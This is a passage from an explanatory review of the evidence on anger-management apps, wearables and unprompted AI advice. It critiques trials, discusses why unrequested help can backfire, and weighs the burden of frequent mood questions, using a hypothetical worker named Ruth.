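Here *x* is the group's first average, *m* is the long-run average of the population it came from, and *r* is the correlation between two scores from the same person. The study does not report *m* or *r*, so the values used here are invented. If *r* is 0.6 and *m* is 14, a group that starts at 15.94 will average about 15.2 the next time, a fall of 0.8 points without any help. If *m* is 11 instead, the group will average about 14.0, a fall of 2.0 points. Regression to the mean would then explain between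 about a quarter and two-thirds of the observed fall of 2.86 points.

The questionnaire also changed from asking about the past four weeks at the start to asking about only the past week at the end, so that the two periods would not overlap. Only the first version would therefore have covered a row from three weeks earlier. The researchers cite earlier work showing that people recall anger differently over long and short periods, and they accept that the new wording probably affected the results.

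A second questionnaire measured how people experience, express and control anger. The average score fell from 52.94 to 50.82. The text describes this drop as significant, but the results table gives p = .060, above the usual .05 limit. That figure may be a misprint, because the test statistic beside it (t = 2.826, with 88 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about .006. Either way, the change was only about a fifth of a standard deviation, and there was again no control group to compare it with. Scores for emotional self-awareness did not rise, although many participants said in interviews that the tool had made them more aware of their anger.

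The results also may not apply to people whose anger is most dangerous. The study excluded people who had committed severe violence in the previous six months, such as choking someone or attacking them with a weapon. This ruled out 51 of the 508 people screened, and the researchers suspect it is one reason so few men took part.

### Wearables alongside therapy

Trials in military personnel and veterans had control groups, but they added technology to therapy, so they can't show what an app does by itself. *Using a Mobile Application in the Treatment of Dysregulated Anger Among Veterans* (Mackintosh, Niehaus and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial that enrolled 58 male veterans in Honolulu in 12 sessions of anger management. One group also used RELAX, which combined an app, a wearable heart-rate monitor and a website where therapists could see what the veterans had practised.

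Anger fell by a clinically meaningful amount in both groups, and the veterans with RELAX did no better than the others. Those with RELAX reported spending less time on therapy homework, so the app may have made practice more efficient. The therapy may also have worked so well that an app could add little. But if the groups were about equal in size, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of about three-quarters of a standard deviation and could easily have missed a smaller one.

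RELAX recorded heart rate and let veterans log their anger and look up coping strategies. The trial therefore tested extra support between sessions rather than prompts sent when veterans were angry.

Winslow, Kwasinski and colleagues (2022), in *Automated stress detection using mobile application and wearable sensors*, tested something closer to a timed prompt. They gave 20 active-duty service members with stress and anger problems cognitive behavioral therapy and a smartwatch, and randomly assigned some of them to also receive an app. When the app inferred stress, rather than anger, from the watch's data, it asked what had caused the stress and made an unsolicited suggestion of a calming exercise.

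Some of the same researchers had tested an earlier version with veterans in Philadelphia (Winslow, Chadderdon and colleagues, 2016, *Development and Clinical Evaluation of an mHealth Application for Stress Management*). They enrolled 16 people, but only seven completed the follow-up. Both trials used the same anger scale, on which people without mental health problems averaged about 50.

| Trial | Group | People at follow-up | Average anger before | Average anger after |
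|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, veterans | Therapy with app | 4 | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| 2016, veterans | Therapy alone | 3 | 66.6 | 71.5 |
| 2022, active duty | Therapy with app | 10 | 64.4 | 55.3 |
| 2022, active duty | Therapy alone | 10 | 69.7 | 65.6 |

In the 2022 trial, anger fell significantly in the app group but not in the group that had therapy alone. Showing that the app helped requires a difference between the groups, and they did not differ significantly at follow-up (p = .063). The app group's average was 10.3 points lower by then, but it had already been 5.3 points lower at the start, so about half of the gap existed before anyone used the app.

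Half of the people who had therapy alone dropped out, while nobody in the app group did. People with the app attended an average of 9.2 sessions, compared with 5.6 for the others. The app may therefore have reduced anger by keeping people in therapy. That would be a benefit, but it would not show that a breathing exercise helps someone who is angry at that moment. Therapists also knew who had the app and used its data in sessions.

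The 2016 trial found a significant difference in anger between the groups (p = .046), but it compared only four people with the app and three without it. Seven scores can be divided into groups of that size in 35 ways. Even if everyone with the app had scored lower than everyone without it, a split that extreme in either direction would occur by chance in 2 of the 35 divisions, or 5.7%. The reported p-value is probably lower because the software used an approximation meant for larger samples. The researchers also partly undid the randomisation by moving a participant who had not used the app into the therapy-only group, where that person's score was one of three.

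Winslow and colleagues describe their stress algorithm as 97.1% accurate, citing the earlier paper. In that paper, 97.1% is the accuracy on the data used to train the algorithm to distinguish sitting quietly from giving a speech in a laboratory. On data held back for testing, accuracy was 91.7%, with false alarms in 12.5% of the calm minutes. The first version also measured skin conductance, whereas the 2022 version used pulse and movement data from a different watch. The 97.1% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the alerts were right in daily life, and no evidence that the algorithm can detect anger.

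### Which activities lower anger

The exercises in these apps were mostly meant to calm the body, and there is good evidence for that choice. In *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal*, Kjærvik and Bushman (2024) analysed 154 studies with 10,189 participants to compare calming activities with ones that raise the heart rate, such as hitting a bag, jogging and cycling. They found that calming activities such as deep breathing, mindfulness and meditation reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.82).

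If one person who did one of these activities and one who didn't were chosen at random, the person who did it would be less angry about 67% of the time. The same calculation gave 54% for the pooled effect of EMIs and JITAIs.

The review does not support the common belief that hard exercise helps people let anger out. According to ScienceAlert, most activities that raise arousal did not reduce anger, and jogging was the most likely to increase it. Ball sports and other playful exercise seemed to be an exception, perhaps because they are fun. These results favor two minutes of slow breathing over a lunchtime run as a prompt from Ruth's app.

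The review doesn't show that a prompt to breathe would reduce anger as much as breathing does, because it compared activities rather than ways of suggesting them. In Bögemann and colleagues' study, stressed students completed 43% of the exercises that the system triggered. At that rate, if breathing reduced anger by 0.63 standard deviations whenever people did it, and ignored prompts had no effect, a prompt would reduce anger by an average of 0.43 × 0.63, or about 0.27 standard deviations. The reduction could be smaller if angry people ignore more prompts than stressed students do.

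### Reappraisal with and without validation

For reappraisal, a language model can suggest a new interpretation instead of leaving the person to find one. Li and Shih tested this in *Managing Anger* with 1,208 full-time workers in the United States.

Each participant wrote at least 80 words about a recent event at work that had made them angry, then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with what they were told was an expert in emotion regulation. The expert was always GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024. It encouraged participants to see the event differently, for example by considering that a colleague might have personal problems. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to Emily Carter, an invented consultant with a fake LinkedIn profile, whose replies came after a delay and contained occasional typing errors.

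The researchers also instructed the model to add validation for about half of the participants under each label. When validating, the model told people that their anger made sense and also claimed to share their feelings. Participants rated their anger about the event from 1 to 7 before and after the conversation, and afterwards rated how well the conversation had helped them regulate it.

| What participants were told | Type of reply | People | Change in anger | Rated success (1 to 7) |
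|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Reappraisal | 283 | −0.92 | 3.44 |
| AI | Reappraisal with validation | 302 | −1.18 | 3.82 |
| Human expert | Reappraisal | 316 | −1.24 | 4.03 |
| Human expert | Reappraisal with validation | 307 | −1.49 | 4.30 |

Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, validation reduced anger by a further 0.26 points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.49). This is a small gain, a little under a fifth of a standard deviation, but adding validation takes almost no effort. Their reported negative feelings in general did not fall significantly further.

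The same kind of reply also reduced anger less when people thought an AI had written it, which Li and Shih call the AI label effect. Validation improved replies about equally under both labels, so the gap in anger reduction barely changed, from 0.32 points without validation to 0.31 with it. Li and Shih nevertheless conclude that validation narrows the gap, because replies labeled as AI with validation did about as well as replies labeled as human without it.

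The way the researchers selected participants may have exaggerated that disadvantage. They excluded 87 people who were assigned to the "human" expert but didn't believe she was human, and who may well have benefited less than those who did. Suppose they were split evenly between the two human-labelled groups. If their anger fell only as much as that of people shown the AI label, including them would reduce the gap without validation from 0.32 to about 0.28 points. If their anger did not fall at all, the gap would be about 0.17. The researchers also recruited 161 extra people for the human-labelled groups alone, so they did not randomise the whole sample across all four groups.

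Average anger across all four groups fell from 5.31 to 4.10, but every group had a conversation. Participants first rated their anger just after describing the event in detail, which may have made them angrier, and some of that anger would probably have faded during any conversation. The experiment can therefore measure the added effects of validation and the label, but not the effect of the conversation itself.

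The task was also probably easier than responding to a prompt on a phone, because participants were recalling an event rather than in the middle of a row, and they had agreed to talk to someone about it. In ALERT, where an exercise arrived during daily life, reappraisal did not improve how people felt. If Ruth's app suggested at 11:40, while the email was still open, that her colleague might be having a hard week, it would be offering an interpretation she had not requested. Current language models are much better than GPT-4o and might suggest more convincing interpretations. But people may still discount good advice from an AI, because the gap appeared even though the same model wrote all the replies.

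### Trials of anger apps

Some newer apps are designed for anger but don't respond to it as it happens. Dillon, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran a small randomised trial to find out whether MARI, an app that trains veterans to stop reading hostility into ambiguous situations, was practical and acceptable. Tundra Space's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of the Mobile Anger Reduction Intervention for Veterans* describes a larger trial with 150 participants, due to end in March 2028. Participants are asked to complete at least five sessions a week for four weeks, whether or not they are angry at the time. If MARI works, Ruth might take the next email less personally, but the trial won't show whether prompts help after she has lost her temper.

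Shift, an app from the University of Melbourne, does change its support according to how angry someone is. Metcalf, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *A Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention (Shift) to Manage Problem Anger After Trauma*, designed it with ten people who had experienced both trauma and problem anger. These people did not find a scale from 1 to 10 useful. One said of their anger, "It's out of control, or it's not." The app therefore asks four times a day which of four stages they are in:

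- **No anger:** it suggests muscle relaxation or information about anger.
- **Frustrated:** it offers six skills, including slow breathing, stopping angry brooding, reframing the situation and speaking assertively.
- **Out of control:** it shows a message, photo, video or song that the person chose when setting up the app.
- **After a crash** (when the anger has given way to shame or regret): it plays a warm message and suggests self-care.

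Shift relies on self-report, so it is subject to the diary paradox, in which someone who is out of control may not stop to answer. Choosing the response in advance is a sensible way to help at that stage, because the app doesn't have to reason with a furious person or generate advice on the spot.

The designers also had to account for a dislike of the exercises that the meta-analysis supports. The ten participants found that many mental health apps overused the word "calm" and gave too many instructions, which made them angrier. One said of an app that told them to take deep breaths, "When I breathe, it makes me angry." Shift still offers a breathing exercise, but only as one of several skills. Another is tensing the muscles, which the designers describe as a way to discharge anger from the body. This fits poorly with the evidence against activities that raise arousal, although briefly tensing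 a muscle is much less strenuous than jogging.

A micro-randomised trial of Shift could show whether any of these prompts reduce anger soon afterwards. Clinical Trials Finder's *A smartphone and wearable tool to manage anger after trauma (Shift)* lists it as starting in November 2024, with a planned 65 participants, and still recruiting. The trial may record too few angry moments to detect a small effect. In the earlier Melbourne study, participants answered 72.5% of the questions, and 13.8% of the usable answers reported high anger. At those rates, 65 people receiving four check-ins a day would report high anger about 260 times in ten days. Most of those reports would probably come from fewer than half of the participants, as they did in the earlier study. The researchers would also have to divide the reports between prompts and no prompts, so they may need to run the trial for considerably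 longer than ten days.

Prompts might also work better if they arrive before people become angry. Turri, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Self‐regulatory control processes in youths*, questioned 62 boys aged 12 to 18 at 7 am and 4 pm on nine weekdays. When a boy had been dwelling on past anger more than usual in the morning, he tended to be angrier in the afternoon, even after the researchers accounted for his anger that morning. Angry brooding could be a useful tailoring variable, because it would give a system several hours to offer help while the person was still calm enough to use it. The boys received no prompts, however, so the study can't show that interrupting the brooding would have prevented the anger.

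## Why can advice nobody asked for backfire?

The people who helped design Shift said that apps telling them to calm down made them angrier, even though trials show that slow breathing reduces anger. Research on helping suggests four reasons. Ruth may take a prompt as a sign that she can't cope, resent the loss of a choice, feel that her anger has been dismissed, or want a different kind of help. These reactions can overlap. Most of the evidence for them comes from people who were neither angry nor looking at a phone.

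### A sign that one can't cope

Most people want to see themselves as competent and independent at work. Asking for help is fairly consistent with that view, because they decide when they need it. Unrequested help can suggest that someone else thinks they are struggling. Psychologists use the term self-threat for an experience that challenges a person's sense of being good or successful.

Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested whether help from an AI has this effect. In their first experiment, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked ChatGPT for help, while others read that a message from ChatGPT had popped up, beginning "Hey, let me help you with this." For two more groups, the helper was a colleague. Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question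 my competence" and said how willing they would be to accept the help.

The second experiment, with 571 workers, used a fictional PowerPoint assistant that either helped on request, offered help and waited for permission, or said it had already drafted the presentation.

| Experiment | Helper | How the help came | Average self-threat | Average willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Colleague | On request | 1.83 | 6.24 |
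| First | Colleague | Unasked | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| First | ChatGPT | On request | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| First | ChatGPT | Unasked | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| Second | PowerPoint assistant | On request | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| Second | PowerPoint assistant | Offered unasked | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| Second | PowerPoint assistant | Done unasked | 2.84 | 5.08 |

In both experiments, workers found unrequested help from an AI more threatening than requested help, but the effects were small. In the first, the difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation and explained less than 1% of the variation in self-threat (ηp² = 0.008). When the help came from a human colleague, the difference was about 0.8 standard deviations (ηp² = 0.069). The gap was smaller with ChatGPT partly because workers found even requested help from an AI more threatening than requested help from the colleague. Harari and Amir suggest that people feel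 better about accepting a colleague's help because they can return the favour.

In the second experiment, the type of help explained about 2% of the variation in self-threat (ηp² = 0.022). Self-threat did not differ significantly between offers of help and finished work (p = .518), and was slightly higher on average with an offer. Harari and Amir had thought an offer might be less threatening, since the worker could still say no. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 points less threat with an offer to 0.36 points more, so the two may still differ. Doing the work unasked raised self-threat by 0.37 points compared with helping on request, so asking permission might remove anywhere from none to about half of that increase.

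Self-threat also seems to explain only part of people's reluctance. In the first experiment, each extra point of self-threat was associated with 0.42 points less willingness to accept help. The 0.33-point rise in self-threat when ChatGPT offered help unasked would account for about 0.14 points of the 0.52-point drop in willingness, or roughly a quarter. In the second experiment, the same calculation gives about half. Even these shares may be too high, because participants answered both sets of questions after reading the same short text, and someone who found the pop-up annoying could have rated it unfavorably on both.

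Workers in both experiments imagined situations involving office work, so the results measure what they said they would do rather than what they did. Harari and Amir chose a presentation partly because other people would judge the result. Neither experiment can show whether a prompt about Ruth's temper would feel more personal than one about her slides, or would matter less because nobody else sees it.

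Studies of couples suggest that noticing help can itself have a downside. Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000) analysed daily diaries in which couples recorded the support they gave and received around a major stressor. Supporters reported many acts of help that their partners did not, and this unnoticed help was linked to better adjustment. Help that people do notice may remind them of the problem or suggest that someone doubts they can handle it. An app can't easily give unnoticed help, because users have to notice a breathing exercise before they can do it.

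Later findings were less clear. In a daily study of 67 couples, Maisel and Gable (2009) found that support, whether noticed or unnoticed, helped only when it was responsive, meaning that it showed understanding, respect and care. A study described by the National Communication Association used the hormone cortisol to measure recovery from stress. It found that support helped when its intention was clear, and did not confirm any advantage for unnoticed support. The researchers suggest that visible support may have worked because the recipients' need for it was explicit. Ruth's need is less explicit if a watch has inferred that she is angry.

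### The loss of a choice

Reactance is the urge to resist when something seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. In *Reactance to Recommendations* (2004), Fitzsimons and Lehmann ran four studies of how consumers respond when a recommendation from an expert or software agent contradicts their first impression. Unsolicited advice of this kind led people to ignore the recommendation and sometimes do the opposite.

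More recent evidence supports reactance theory for advice in general. In *Pushing Reactance Theory*, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025) ran a web experiment with 955 people to test the theory's claim that resistance develops when people first see a threat to their freedom and then react against it. This explanation fitted the data better than the alternatives they considered.

Reactance is a particular problem for an anger app because researchers often measure it partly by how angry or aggressive a message makes people feel. If Ruth reads "Take two minutes to breathe" as an order, she may become angry with the app as well as her colleague, and her next answer on the slider won't distinguish between the two.

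The consumer studies also suggest that a prompt to reappraise will provoke more reactance than a prompt to breathe. A suggestion that Ruth's colleague might be having a hard week contradicts her first impression that his email was unfair, whereas a breathing exercise leaves her free to think what she likes about him. This is only a prediction, because nobody in these studies was choosing how to deal with anger.

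People can feel forced to use an app even when they are free to decline its exercises. For *Health-Promoting Effects and Everyday Experiences With a Mental Health App*, Hiller, Götzl and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 young people individually and 11 others in focus groups after they had used the AI4U app for 40 days. Participants could decline an exercise, mute the alarms or reschedule, and the researchers had explained beforehand that the app was not meant to interfere with their lives. Even so, six of the 16 interviewees and one focus group member said they sometimes felt forced to use it. One said he would have dropped out if an app had told him "You have to become better."

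Participants may have felt some of that pressure because they wanted to be good research participants. But half of the interviewees also found it burdensome to interrupt what they were doing, and ordinary users would have the same problem. One focus group member was less bothered by the suggestions because she knew she could decline them, so the freedom to refuse can help, but only if people feel they have it.

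### Anger that goes unrecognised

A friend who tells an angry person to "look at it from his side" may be right, but the angry person may feel that the friend hasn't listened. *Sense or sensibility* (2017) reports two experiments on this problem, with 276 and 187 participants. Each participant imagined a situation that would cause one emotion, such as anger, sadness, worry or regret, then rated four possible replies from a friend. One reply offered validation and sympathy, one offered a more positive way of seeing the situation, and the other two combined both in different orders.

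In the first experiment, participants imagined being angry at a friend who returned a borrowed car too late for them to use it for a job interview. In the second, they imagined being angry at someone who falsely accused them of betrayal. Both times, they rated the reply that offered a new perspective without validation as the worst of the four. They were more open to that reply when they imagined feeling worry or regret.

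The researchers' explanation is that angry people tend to be certain that someone else is to blame. A new perspective challenges that certainty, while validation supports it. A worried person doesn't yet know what will happen and may welcome another interpretation. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not test it directly.

The order of validation and advice made no clear difference for anger. In the first experiment, people preferred validation alone to validation with advice, in either order. In the second, they rated all three replies containing validation about equally. An app that validates Ruth's anger and then immediately explains her colleague's point of view may still seem less sympathetic than one that only validates it.

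These ratings measure what people expected to like, not what would have made them less angry. Participants also imagined phoning a friend to talk about the event, so they had invited some kind of reply. Li and Shih did measure anger, and it fell slightly more when the AI added validation.

Giving angry people what they want can also be a bad idea. *Sense or sensibility* describes earlier research by Wetzer and colleagues in which angry people wanted listeners to validate their feelings and turn against the person responsible. Ruth might enjoy hearing that her colleague is a coward, but she could then write him a worse reply. An app can acknowledge that the email was upsetting without criticising him.

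### The wrong kind of help

Even people who want help may get the wrong kind. Shu, Bolger and Ochsner, in *Social Emotion Regulation Strategies Are Differentially Helpful for Anxiety and Sadness* (2021), asked 100 people to describe one event that was making them anxious and another that was making them sad. They then rated, from 1 to 9, how helpful advice and emotional support would be. Another 88 people read some of these descriptions and rated the same two kinds of help.

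| Emotion | Who rated the help | Advice | Emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | People with the problem | 7.05 | 6.93 |
| Anxiety | Helpers | 7.91 | 6.78 |
| Sadness | People with the problem | 6.43 | 7.11 |
| Sadness | Helpers | 6.68 | 7.99 |

Sad people expected advice to help less than emotional support, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Anxious people expected the two to help about equally, but helpers expected advice to help anxious people more than support would, by about 0.6 standard deviations. An app designer could easily make the helpers' mistake when deciding which feeling should trigger which prompt.

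Shu and colleagues did not study anger. They recruited only people who wanted support, because earlier work suggested that open help might benefit only those who want it. In a second study, people also received written help from strangers, which suggested either changing the situation or seeing it differently. How helpful they found each kind of suggestion depended on their emotion, at least after the researchers adjusted for differences such as usual levels of anxiety and depression.

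Shu and colleagues also describe a long-standing view that practical help suits problems people can control, while emotional help suits those they can't. By that reasoning, Ruth might benefit more from help with correcting the record than from a breathing exercise, because she can still change the false impression the email gave her manager. She may need both, since an angry correction could do further damage.

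The strength of an emotion may matter as much as its type. For *Effectiveness of Extrinsic Emotion Regulation Strategies in Text-Based Online Communication* (2023), Nozaki and Mikolajczak had 116 Japanese students post about upsetting experiences on a private forum and reply to one another for three weeks. The students rated how strong their negative emotion was when they posted, and later how much each reply had relieved it, both from 1 to 5. The researchers counted how many sentences in each of the 1,823 replies offered practical solutions, reappraisal, empathy or other kinds of help.

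When the emotion was relatively mild for that student, each sentence of problem-solving or reappraisal was associated with about 0.18 points more relief. When it was relatively intense, the estimates were −0.01 for problem-solving and 0.02 for reappraisal, so the advice had no clear effect, good or bad. One explanation is that people have to think about a new interpretation before it can help, and intense emotion makes this harder. Across all posts, each sentence of empathy was associated with 0.14 points more relief.

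If anger works the same way, reappraisal may fail just when a rule such as "above 80" would trigger it. But the forum study combined many negative emotions and did not report anger separately. The students had also asked for replies. Those who replied chose what to write, so differences between the replies or the problems could explain some of the results.

The study provides even less evidence about breathing exercises. Only about 3% of replies contained advice to relax, and the estimated effect was so uncertain that the advice could have helped or harmed. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, outside raters thought such advice made letters to a sad or anxious stranger more effective, although the strangers were fictional.

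People may want help rethinking an upsetting event (reappraisal) even when they can't use it well. In *The Dynamics of Interpersonal Emotion Regulation* (Pauw and colleagues, 2025), 104 people each talked to a listener for eight minutes about something upsetting. The speaker and listener then watched a recording of the conversation in 20-second pieces and rated it. When speakers' emotions were stronger, they wanted more emotional support and more help with rethinking, although the researchers had predicted they would want less help with rethinking. Listeners gave less of that help at those moments, according to Simply Psychology's summary.

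Speakers tended to get the kind of support they wanted. Pauw and colleagues suggest that this may explain why talking feels helpful even when people don't recover from the event, because the emotional support they seek may bring only brief relief. The researchers did not test recovery, so they rely on earlier research for this part of the argument. They studied pairs of strangers, mostly young adults, and did not randomise the support. Still, the study shows why app designers shouldn't assume that the help people ask for will work.

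Some people also recognise that an exercise might help but don't want it yet. In the AI4U interviews, one participant refused exercises during acute stress and preferred to get suggestions once he had calmed down. Another said he ignored suggestions at difficult times even though they could have helped. Two others doubted the value of repeatedly reporting their feelings when stressed. Only a few participants described this kind of avoidance, and they were talking about distress in general rather than anger.

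### People who want the reminder

By contrast, more of the AI4U participants, six of the 16 interviewees and two focus group members, preferred to use the app when they felt bad. One interviewee answered more questions at those times because she saw little need to when she was well. Six interviewees and one focus group member said they would not have taken a break without a prompt. "The app allowed me, so to speak, to take breaks", one of them said, "because it prescribed them to me."

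A system that waited for a request would give little or no help to someone like that, or to the students in Bögemann and colleagues' study who rarely started exercises themselves. Hiller and colleagues speculate that a prompt may sometimes need to disrupt a routine to change it. If Ruth is typing a furious reply, the interruption itself may help, whatever exercise comes with it.

Hiller and colleagues interviewed only people who had completed the 40 days, which probably makes the app look somewhat better than it was. Most interviewees were students or had finished the more academic level of secondary school. The interviews are good evidence that reactions differ, but they can't show how common each reaction would be among ordinary users.

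People can also benefit from help they don't value much. In the cortisol study described by the National Communication Association, emotional support still aided recovery in people who placed less value on it. *Sense or sensibility* cites research suggesting that a new perspective may bring longer-lasting recovery than sympathy, although other studies have not found this. If Ruth swiped away the idea that her colleague was panicking but found it more convincing on the bus home, the prompt would still be recorded as a failure in a rating collected at 11:42.

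But a designer can use this argument to excuse almost any bad prompt by claiming that the benefit will come later. Ruth also has to keep the app long enough to benefit. A claim of delayed help needs evidence from later measurements, and in ALERT, reappraisal exercises had still not improved people's feelings half an hour afterwards.

### From these studies to an anger prompt

The main studies differ from an automated anger prompt in different ways.

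| Study | Who or what gave the help | Was it about anger? | Was the help unasked? | What kind of situation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harari and Amir | An AI or a colleague | No | Yes, in some groups | Imagined office work |
| Fitzsimons and Lehmann | Experts and software agents | No | Yes | Consumer choices |
| *Sense or sensibility* | A friend | Yes, in some groups | No | Imagined events |
| Shu and colleagues | Strangers online | No | No | Real events |
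| Nozaki and Mikolajczak | Other students online | Not separately | No | Real events on the forum |
| Hiller and colleagues | An app | Not separately | Usually | Daily life, described in interviews |
| Li and Shih | An AI, sometimes presented as human | Yes | No | Real events, recalled later |

Researchers have directly tested three of the relevant links. Workers who imagined getting unrequested help from an AI on an office task felt slightly more self-threat. People who imagined being angry expected to dislike being offered a new perspective without validation. An AI's reappraisal of a past event reduced anger slightly more when it came with validation.

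The other steps are inferences, because none of these studies measured what happens when an app gives someone unrequested advice while they are angry. It is plausible that a prompt about Ruth's temper would threaten her sense of competence, that she would get angrier because she felt ordered to breathe, and that intense anger would stop her from using the phone's suggestion to see the email differently.

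A micro-randomised trial could test these steps. When people reported strong anger, the app could randomly show them an exercise, the same exercise after a sentence of validation, or nothing. It could then ask how angry they were and whether the message made them feel judged or pushed. If the exercise increased both anger and the feeling of being pushed, reactance would be a likely explanation. If anger stayed the same and people ignored the exercise, the prompt was more likely useless than harmful.

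## Can frequent questions and prompts do harm?

Even if Ruth's app always detected her anger correctly and suggested only exercises that work, its questions alone could help or hurt her. The app interrupts her six times a day to ask how irritated she is. When the 13:15 question arrives, she is absorbed in a claim and hasn't thought about the email for an hour. To answer, she has to check how she feels, which reminds her of the email.

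### Noticing an emotion or dwelling on it

*Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* describes what could cause reactivity, a change brought about by being asked. People read a question, think about its meaning, examine their feelings and choose an answer. They soon learn which questions to expect, so they may also monitor their feelings between prompts. If so, more prompts a day should have a stronger effect.

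Frequent questions could help Ruth or harm her. She might notice her anger at 60 instead of 90, realise that this colleague's emails set her off, and go for a walk before replying. But the questions might also make her ruminate, which means dwelling repeatedly on a bad feeling and its causes. Rumination is a particular concern with anger because, in the study of teenage boys by Turri and colleagues, brooding in the morning predicted anger in the afternoon.

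Kauer, Reid and colleagues (2012), in *Self-monitoring Using Mobile Phones in the Early Stages of Adolescent Depression*, studied 114 Australians aged 14 to 24 whose doctors thought they had at least mild mental health problems. A phone prompted them four times a day for two to four weeks. The study randomly assigned 68 of them to answer questions about mood and stress as well as their activities, and the other 46 to answer questions only about activities, sleep, diet and exercise. The table shows average scores at the start and at a follow-up six weeks after the monitoring ended.

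| Measure | Questions about feelings | Other questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional self-awareness (0 to 132) | 61.6 to 68.9 | 61.1 to 62.2 |
| Depression (0 to 42) | 20.4 to 13.5 | 19.4 to 12.5 |
| Brooding (0 to 20) | 14.0 to 11.7 | 12.8 to 11.2 |

In a study by Kauer and colleagues, questions about feelings made young people more aware of their emotions and did not increase brooding. Depression fell by 6.9 points both in the group that monitored its feelings and in the comparison group, yet the researchers conclude that monitoring reduces depression by raising awareness. In their statistical model, greater awareness was linked to depression falling about 0.62 points a week faster in the monitoring group. Everything else about the monitoring was linked to depression falling about 0.59 points a week more slowly, which almost cancels the benefit. The second estimate was not statistically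 significant and may be noise, but it would also fit if the questions helped in one way and hurt in another. The researchers also did not randomise awareness itself, so people may have understood their emotions better because they had become less depressed.

A later review, *A collaborative realist review of remote measurement technologies for depression*, also found that self-monitoring consistently raised young people's emotional self-awareness, but that its effect on depression remained inconclusive.

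Studies that varied how often people were prompted or which emotions they reported have found little effect on mood. In *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, people became clearer about their emotions over time whether they received many prompts a day or few, and their mood showed no systematic trend in either group. In *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life*, people who reported only positive or only negative emotions for a week showed no change in their emotions or depressive symptoms as a result. Most were students, however, and the earlier studies that did find reactivity had lasted two to six weeks. In *Reactivity to smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment of depressive symptoms (MoodMonitor)*, van Ballegooijen, Ruwaard and colleagues (2016) planned a better test, a 12-week randomised trial in which one group would rate its mood and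 another its energy. Prompts would interrupt both groups, so a difference between them would point to the effect of thinking about mood.

The best summary of the evidence for people with diagnosed mood disorders is *Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions in Depression* (Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues, 2026). The review covered eight randomised trials with 1,230 participants and found no clear effect of mood monitoring on depression in bipolar disorder (−0.08 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.15). Across two trials in people with depression alone, monitoring programmes had a small benefit of borderline significance after 12 months.

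None of these trials used EMA. Most participants rated their mood once a day, and some only once a week. Every programme also included another component, such as calls from a nurse when the data looked worrying, or lessons in cognitive behavioral therapy. A benefit from these additions could have hidden a harm from the monitoring. The review therefore doesn't establish that asking people about their mood six times a day is harmless.

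Interviews show more variation than the averages do. In seven of the studies reviewed in *The User Experience of Ambulatory Assessment and Mood Monitoring in Bipolar Disorder*, participants felt that monitoring had worsened their mood or anxiety, often because they had to keep recording that they felt bad. Some became fixated on their low mood and began to doubt that they would recover. These accounts can't prove that monitoring caused the decline, because a person whose mood is falling will also record more low scores. But they describe the mechanism that critics fear, which a trial's average can easily miss.

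### Burden and habituation

Even a question that leaves mood unchanged takes time and attention. In Goulding and colleagues' trial of an app for bipolar disorder, participants completed 78% of daily check-ins in the first week, 64% in the fourth and 47% in the sixteenth. The students in Bögemann and colleagues' study also answered fewer questionnaires as the months passed. In *Recommendations for Research and Clinical Implementation of Ambulatory Assessment*, Astill Wright, Rawsthorne and colleagues (2026) combined the findings of seven reviews of monitoring that lasted at least three months. Adherence was 64%, and 28% of participants dropped out. The researchers say this may point to usability problems or adverse events.

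Some people keep answering but stop thinking about the question. This is a form of habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they meet it. If Ruth drags the slider to 30 out of habit, the app will record a calm afternoon and offer her nothing, however angry she is.

Prompts can also lose their effect. *Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations* (Guan, 2026) reviewed 61 JITAIs for people aged 10 to 25. In one small study, prompts reduced the time participants spent sitting, but the effect was no longer significant in the second and third weeks. But the ROOM exercises kept reducing negative emotions throughout the three-week trial.

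Jamalabadi, Koosha and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the frequency of ecological momentary assessments using signal processing*, warn that too many questions can overwhelm people, while too few can create false patterns in the data. If Ruth is angriest on Tuesdays and Thursdays but the app asks only on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, its data will suggest that she is rarely angry.

### Asking fewer, better questions

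Adaptive EMA tries to reduce the burden by choosing questions according to what the system already knows. Schneider, Junghaenel and colleagues (2023), in *Just-in-time adaptive ecological momentary assessment (JITA-EMA)*, start from the problem that a JITAI acts on single measurements, errors included. The typical error in a score is

error = (standard deviation of the scores) × √(1 − reliability)

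Emotion scales with three to five questions usually track changes within a person with a reliability of 0.6 to 0.8. Ruth's scores have a standard deviation of 16, so a reliability of 0.7 gives a typical error of about 9 points, and even a reliability of 0.9 gives an error of 5. More questions would reduce the error but also tire her.

Schneider and colleagues' solution draws on computerised school tests that give each pupil different questions. The system works from a bank of questions that researchers have already tested, so it knows which ones are most informative at each level of a feeling. It then proceeds as follows:

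1. It guesses the person's current state from earlier answers, for example from how she usually feels at that time of day.
2. It asks the question that is most informative at that level.
3. It updates its estimate and the range of plausible values around it.
4. It stops once it is confident, say 95% sure, that the person is above or below the threshold. Otherwise it asks another question.

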